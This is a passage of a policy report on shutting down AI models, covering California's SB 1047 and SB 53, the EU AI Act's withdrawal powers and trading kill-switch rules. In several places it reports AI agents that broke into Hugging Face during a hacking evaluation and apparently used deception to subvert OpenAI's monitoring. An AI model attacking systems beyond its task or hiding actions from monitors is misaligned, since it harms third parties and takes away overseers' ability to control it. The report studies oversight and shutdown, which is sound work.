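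According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the person who altered it exceeded both the cost limit and the limit on operations. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $52 million, so someone could have spent tens of millions of dollars altering a model while the original developer remained responsible for it. However, the bill's definition of a derivative is badly worded, and on one reading it excludes copies that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, which would have been by far the most common kind.

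The remaining burden on open-weight developers was heavy, but the bill eased it by requiring only reasonable care and by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. It also imposed the duty at the right time, since release is the developer's last chance to control what happens to the weights.

### Newsom's veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

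The governor objected mainly to the bill's choice of models. The shutdown requirement was not among the reasons he gave in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, but agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

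An earlier version of the bill would have partly met the first objection. In the spring of 2024, the bill also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above the threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The final text dropped that test, so it did not cover smaller models of equal ability.

The complaint about basic functions is a weak objection to the shutdown duty, because a developer needs much the same controls to stop a model whether customers use it to write recipes or to manage a power grid. It makes more sense as an objection to the testing and documentation duties, whose cost might be out of proportion to a harmless use.

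### How the disclosure disappeared from SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on transparency. In July 2025, an Assembly committee considered whether it should mention shutdown. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) reported that Wiener had agreed to an amendment under which developers would disclose whether they could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled by" them. The amendment would not have required them to have this ability. Like the final text of SB 1047, it did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

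Even this modest rule was dropped before SB 53 became law. Lawmakers amended the bill on 17 July and twice more in early September, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not mention shutdown. It instead requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach a list of subjects, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A company can meet this requirement without revealing whether it could shut its model down.

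The legislature does not seem to have explained the omission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis, lists how lawmakers had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and simplified the disclosure requirements. They may have dropped the shutdown disclosure as part of that simplification. Dropping it was a mistake, because it would have cost companies almost nothing and shown the public which of them claimed they could shut down their models.

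SB 53 could still make a shutdown promise binding indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. For example, if a company's framework committed it to suspending any model that hides its actions from monitoring, and the company left such a model running, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. But the company could avoid this risk by writing a vaguer framework, and it may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

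### What the state learns, and what it can do about it

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline is fast enough to inform an emergency decision, but the law gives nobody the power to make one. The office can review the report and pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The attorney general can sue for fines, but the law does not provide for an injunction to stop a model.

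The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face breach did neither. The July 2025 version also counted property damage, so it might have covered the breach if Hugging Face's losses qualified. Under the final law, the best argument for reporting the breach would be that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so that exclusion is less of an obstacle than the broad one in H.R. 9917. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

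Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was already working on its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bennett says the version its legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in several respects. The table compares that version with the two California bills. New York settled the final terms later, so the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may differ from that version.

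| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (legislature's 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours |
| **Independent audits** | Every year from 2026 | None required | Required |
| **Largest fines on developers** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

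Audits and quick reports would help a state find out that a model was dangerous, but neither would stop the model. In October 2026, Perez found that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. His finding describes state laws as a group, so it is weaker evidence about any one of them, such as Illinois's SB 315, than the text of SB 53 is about California's law.

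### A shutdown rule for California again?

The idea has returned to California with an unexpected supporter, OpenAI, which proposed a standing duty to Newsom in October 2026. The proposal goes further than the vetoed bill because developers would have to use their shutdown mechanisms as well as build them. OpenAI also suggested giving computing providers their own duties, which resembles SB 1047's rule for data centres. The proposal is still far from becoming law, and Congress could override whatever California adopts.

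A new bill could also answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where people use AI. The vetoed bill made the developer consider how a shutdown would affect critical infrastructure, but the operator of a water plant is often the only one of the two who knows that the plant depends on the developer's model. A state could require the operator to be able to disconnect the AI from the pumps and run them by hand, and to practise doing so. This would also work for an open-weight model, because the operator controls its own copy. It would not affect copies running elsewhere, so it could supplement a duty on developers but not replace one.

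## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two separate sets of rules that deal with stopping AI. One covers "high-risk" systems, defined mostly by their use. These rules should, for example, let the operator of a water plant interrupt an AI system that helps control the pumps. The other set covers general-purpose models such as Claude, which can serve almost any use. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to an aircraft, and the most powerful general-purpose models to a jet engine that can go into many kinds of machine.

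### A stop button for high-risk systems

High-risk uses of AI include hiring, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and medical devices. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them while they run. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to override a system's output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The supplier can build in the controls or specify measures for the customer to put in place.

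The safe-state requirement matters because a sudden stop can itself cause damage. At the water plant, the procedure would have to leave the valves where they cause no flooding. But Perez points out that such stop rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

The button stops one customer's system and leaves the underlying model running for everyone else. The accountant's assistant would probably not need one, since bookkeeping is not a listed use, but the same software would need one if it decided who got a loan.

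Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a supplier that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must itself immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell its distributors and customers. Because this duty depends on a suspected breach, it might not cover a system that complied with the Act but still turned out to be dangerous.

Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market at those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If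 a hospital buys a system for sorting scans in July 2028 and the manufacturer never significantly changes the design, the Act may never require a stop button on it.

### What the Commission can ask of a developer

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This power took effect on 2 August 2026.

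Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion. The top daily fine in H.R. 9917 would take more than three months to reach that amount.

The Act is vague about when the Commission may use the power. The Commission can demand safety measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger on a large scale. The Act does not repeat that condition for withdrawal, which needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act requires less evidence for taking a model off the market than for making its developer add a safety measure such as a better filter.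 A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

### From the first question to a withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It can then demand documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act.

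The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt an evaluation by raising an alert.

The evaluators could get much deeper access than CAISI can insist on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which contains the procedural rules, allows the European Commission to demand the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

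Few of these steps have to come before a withdrawal:

| Step | Required before a request to withdraw? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | No | None |
| Request for information | No | The Commission sets one each time |
| Evaluation of the model | No, but the Commission needs one before it requests safety measures | The Commission sets a deadline for access |
| Structured dialogue with the developer | No | None |
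| Fine for refusing | Comes afterwards | The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

The procedural rules also allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The rules do not require notice or a hearing beforehand, so in principle an order could follow within a day of the Commission learning of the danger.

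This route has weaknesses. A developer can follow every rule and still have a dangerous model, so there may be no breach to find. The Commission can fine a developer for not complying with measures requested under Article 93, but the list of conduct it can fine doesn't mention interim orders, so the penalty for ignoring one is unclear.

The articles that the procedural rules are based on do not mention interim measures either. They authorise the Commission to set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a company could argue in court that this does not cover a new power to remove models. The Commission would presumably answer that the order is an urgent form of a power it already has. It could avoid this dispute by requesting a withdrawal directly under Article 93.

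Deadlines could also cause delay, because the period starts on the next working day. If the Commission gave a developer 24 hours on a Friday evening, which is when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic in June, the 24 hours would apparently begin on Monday.

### Does the power imply a duty to be ready?

Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 requires a developer to maintain shutdown capability. One argument for an implied duty relies on the word "negligently" in Article 101. A developer that cannot withdraw its model because it never prepared to do so has arguably been negligent, and the Commission could fine it. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to prepare, but a failure to prepare would become apparent only during an emergency. Withdrawing a model from one market is also much easier than stopping it everywhere.

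The duty to reduce systemic risks is a more promising basis. It applies to developers of the most advanced models, and the risks include loss of human control. The AI Office could reasonably argue that a developer with no tested way to stop its model has not dealt with that risk. The office could ask for the results of a timed shutdown drill in an ordinary request for information, without waiting for an incident.

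The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not.

In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable under their own criteria. They also promise to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, whereas H.R. 9917 allows 15 days for any incident. Mondaq notes that the guidance on reducing risk includes releasing a model in stages, which makes a later withdrawal easier.

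The promise to withdraw a model commits a company to a result, but the company could sign it without testing whether it can deliver that result. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, but that happens only after a withdrawal has failed. Perez proposes an explicit duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each site where somebody can halt it. He would also add an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. The Act's rules on general-purpose models have no obvious equivalent to this power, since Article 93 is addressed to the developer.

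### Leaving a market and stopping a model

Making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of business, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A developer that withdrew its model from the EU could therefore keep serving customers in America and Asia, and its staff could keep using the model. The load on its servers might barely change. In this report's terms, such a withdrawal is a suspension for one region, which may fall far short of a shutdown.

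A regional block is at least feasible. The developer would have to sort users by location, which is easier than sorting them by nationality, as the June order required Anthropic to do. It could refuse requests from European internet addresses and close accounts with European billing addresses, and its hosting partners would have to do the same. Some use would still get through, because a person in Munich can disguise her location and an American company's software may pass on requests from its European customers.

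In product law, a withdrawal generally stops further supply, while a recall deals with what customers already have. If a model runs on the developer's servers, cutting off access does both. The distinction matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can stop its own supply but cannot recall downloaded copies.

Withdrawing a model from the EU market would also do little against an agent that attacks European computers from servers elsewhere. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone, so there was no market to withdraw it from. The Act has exemptions for research, but according to Newsit's Greek news report *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that such incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during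 internal research. That might justify a fine. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' attacks in July. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

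The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more accurate because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, asked about copyright and training data. None of the published descriptions mentions a question about shutting a model down.

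On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or withdraw AI models, or "even recall" them, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still had incomplete information. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar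 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December or January. The Commission replied that it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. It does not appear to have asked any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

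### Does the procedure suit an emergency?

On paper, the Commission's power suits an emergency fairly well. The Commission can act before an incident, whereas the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for one under H.R. 9917. It can also skip the dialogues with the developer, and its right to inspect a model should give it better evidence than a developer's account over the phone. Its powers could cover a serious jailbreak that nobody had yet exploited, the situation Sacks described in June.

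The main doubt is whether the Commission would act in time. Three and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the detailed questions of 6 November. That pace may be sensible for investigating a possible breach of the law after the danger has passed, and it doesn't show how the Commission would respond to an attack in progress. But a regulator that learns of some incidents from newspapers would struggle to order anything within hours. Although the AI Office announced 38 extra staff in July, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October.

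Campaigners want the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that wrote to the Commission's leaders in July, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's initial response to the Hugging Face breach as silence.

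Withdrawing a model would also be a political decision, since most of the models concerned are American. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Act does not require the Commission to consider such threats, but they could make it hesitate when the evidence is uncertain, as it is most likely to be in an emergency.

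## Mandatory kill switches in automated trading

EU financial law requires firms that trade by computer to keep a working way of stopping their trading systems, which the EU's AI Act never expressly requires of AI developers for their models. The United States has an older trading rule with a similar purpose. Trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. The best-known case is Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

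### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The fullest account of Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled its case against Knight. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

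In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it used the same setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. From 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
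2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept trading after it had filled each customer's order.
3. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.
4. Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

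Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

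The engineers tried to repair the system before stopping it. Returning to an earlier version is a standard remedy for faulty software, including AI models, but here the earlier version contained the fault. If the losses had built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after ten minutes would have saved roughly $360 million. Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The firm knew how to automate shutdowns, since another part of it automatically stopped certain trading strategies when they passed their loss limits.

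### The US market access rule

Knight was already subject to the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), most of which had applied since July 2011. The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Most investors can reach an exchange only through one of these firms, so their orders have to pass through the controls the rule requires.

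A firm must have controls reasonably designed to stop an order from reaching the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an abnormal price or size. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

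The SEC's summary of these requirements does not mention a kill switch. The agency still found that Knight had broken its general duty to manage risk, partly because Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident. The AI Office could read the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks similarly. But a firm may not realise what a general duty requires until after an accident, so an explicit requirement is better.

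Knight had also carried out the annual reviews. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate without noticing that it said Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that it complied. An earlier mistake with test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, but Knight had fixed only the system involved.

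Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost the firm.

### The EU's "kill functionality"

The European requirement is more explicit. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order, since otherwise it could not cancel only one client's orders.

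A firm can combine several switches and procedures to meet this requirement, according to *Kill functionality* (2017) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators. But one decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, immediately. The trading software company CQG sells a version of this. According to its *Emergency Controls*, a user can cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm, among other categories, after a confirmation prompt.

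The people who run the trading algorithms can stop them, and compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be able at any time to contact someone who does.

The European Commission's regulation combines this emergency control with several others:

- **Preset limits.** Before using an algorithm, the firm must limit the number, price and value of its orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
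- **Monitoring.** The trader and an independent risk team must watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- **Written procedures and tests.** The firm needs a policy for using the kill functionality, which it must review and test every year with its other continuity arrangements. It must also test whether its controls can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and check periodically that senior staff can reach each other in an emergency outside trading hours.
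- **Annual assessment.** The firm's risk team must write a report on its systems and its compliance. Senior management must approve the report, and the firm must correct any deficiencies.

Some firms let clients trade directly through their systems, and those clients may resell the access to their own clients. The firm must then be able to tell the streams of orders apart, though it does not have to know who the final customers are. An AI developer needs user identifiers to block one person behind a shared account, and these could likewise be anonymous.

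A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. Even if Knight had cancelled every open order after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

### Do the controls work?

An accident at Citigroup in London is a useful test because many of the required controls were in place. On 2 May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the amount into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), published by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, the controls reduced the order in several steps:

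| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspension of 242 orders during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

These controls stopped about 94% of the order. The trading algorithm was also spreading the sales over the whole day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest 14 minutes after entering the order. During the accident, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

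The cancellation worked, but the people assigned to monitor the trades did not prompt it. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of the alerts it received. That team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader had also seen a window with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and had overridden every one that could be overridden. A hard block on the total size of an order would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's London desk did not have one, although its equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013.

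The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator responsible for the soundness of large financial firms, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The two authorities fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

Wider reviews give a somewhat better picture. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls for checking orders before sending them, but some had outdated policies, tested too few market conditions or had not clearly decided who was responsible for a control. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls*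 (2025).

A sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022 prompted ESMA and national regulators to conduct a similar check across the EU in 2024. Most firms had the controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

The legal duties therefore seem to have led most firms to build controls, but have been less effective in getting firms to maintain them and respond to alerts. The evidence on the kill functionality itself is weaker. The FCA's 2025 review reports no separate findings on it, and Citigroup's trader cancelled a single order, which is easier than withdrawing all orders. The public record may also make the controls look worse than they are, because regulators publish detailed accounts of failures while most successful interventions go unreported.

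### What AI developers could adopt

An AI developer could set limits before deployment on how many actions an agent may take, how much money it may spend and which outside systems it may contact. As in trading, the agent would stop automatically when it reached a limit, and a designated person would have to restart it. OpenAI's staff might have looked harder at the warning they received in June 2026 if the evaluation had stopped and they had needed to restart it.

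Warnings that staff can dismiss with a click are less useful, as the Citigroup case shows. ESMA recommends making traders take a more active step to override a warning, such as re-entering the order details. An AI developer could likewise require an engineer to write down why a flagged run is safe to continue.

Limits work best for actions a program can count. An accountant could cap how much her AI assistant pays out in a day, much as a broker caps its exposure. Like throttling, such limits would do little against a single dangerous answer.

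The requirement to write and test procedures is easier to apply to AI. H.R. 9917 does not mention drills, but if CISA wanted to add them, it could take much of the wording from the EU's trading rules. Citigroup's experience suggests that a drill should cover the whole process, from the first alert to the last hosting partner, because a developer could test each system successfully and still miss a gap between them.

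Developers could also give their safety staff the access that compliance staff have at trading firms, so that they can suspend a model in an emergency without first persuading the product team. ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A developer could ask for the same right in its contracts with hosting partners.

### Where the comparison fails

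An unexecuted order is held at one trading venue, which can cancel it even if the firm that sent it cannot. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires venues to have their own kill functionality. A venue must use it when a firm that is technically unable to delete its own orders asks for help, and after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading.

An AI agent can act on many computers that its developer does not run, and no central venue lists those actions or can cancel them. In July, Hugging Face could only lock OpenAI's agents out, and OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know about the attack. A cloud company could provide a second kill switch for the model, as California's SB 1047 would have required, but the switch could not reverse what an agent had already done elsewhere.

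Regulators also control access to exchanges. Investors trade through firms that have legal duties and can trace each order to its source. People can run open-weight models without going through a comparable firm, so a rule for AI developers would leave out far more activity than a rule for brokers does.

Trading errors are also easier to detect than harmful actions by AI agents. Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted position when the market opened, though they did not understand its cause. OpenAI took more than eight days to notice unusual activity connected with the Hugging Face attack. The EU's five-second alerts work because trading firms can measure prices, orders and positions continuously, whereas an agent's harmful actions may look like ordinary computer use.

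A trading firm also bears much of the cost of its own mistakes. Knight stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars, yet it did not install better controls. An AI developer may have even less incentive if its agents mainly damage other companies, so regulators would probably need to inspect its controls more closely than they inspect a broker's.

Shutting down a trading system is usually less harmful than shutting down a deployed AI model. A broker's customers can often use another broker, and stock exchanges close overnight, which gives engineers time for repairs. A hospital may need its AI model at any hour and have no immediate substitute. Automatic cut-offs like those in trading would therefore suit individual AI agents and accounts better than an entire model.
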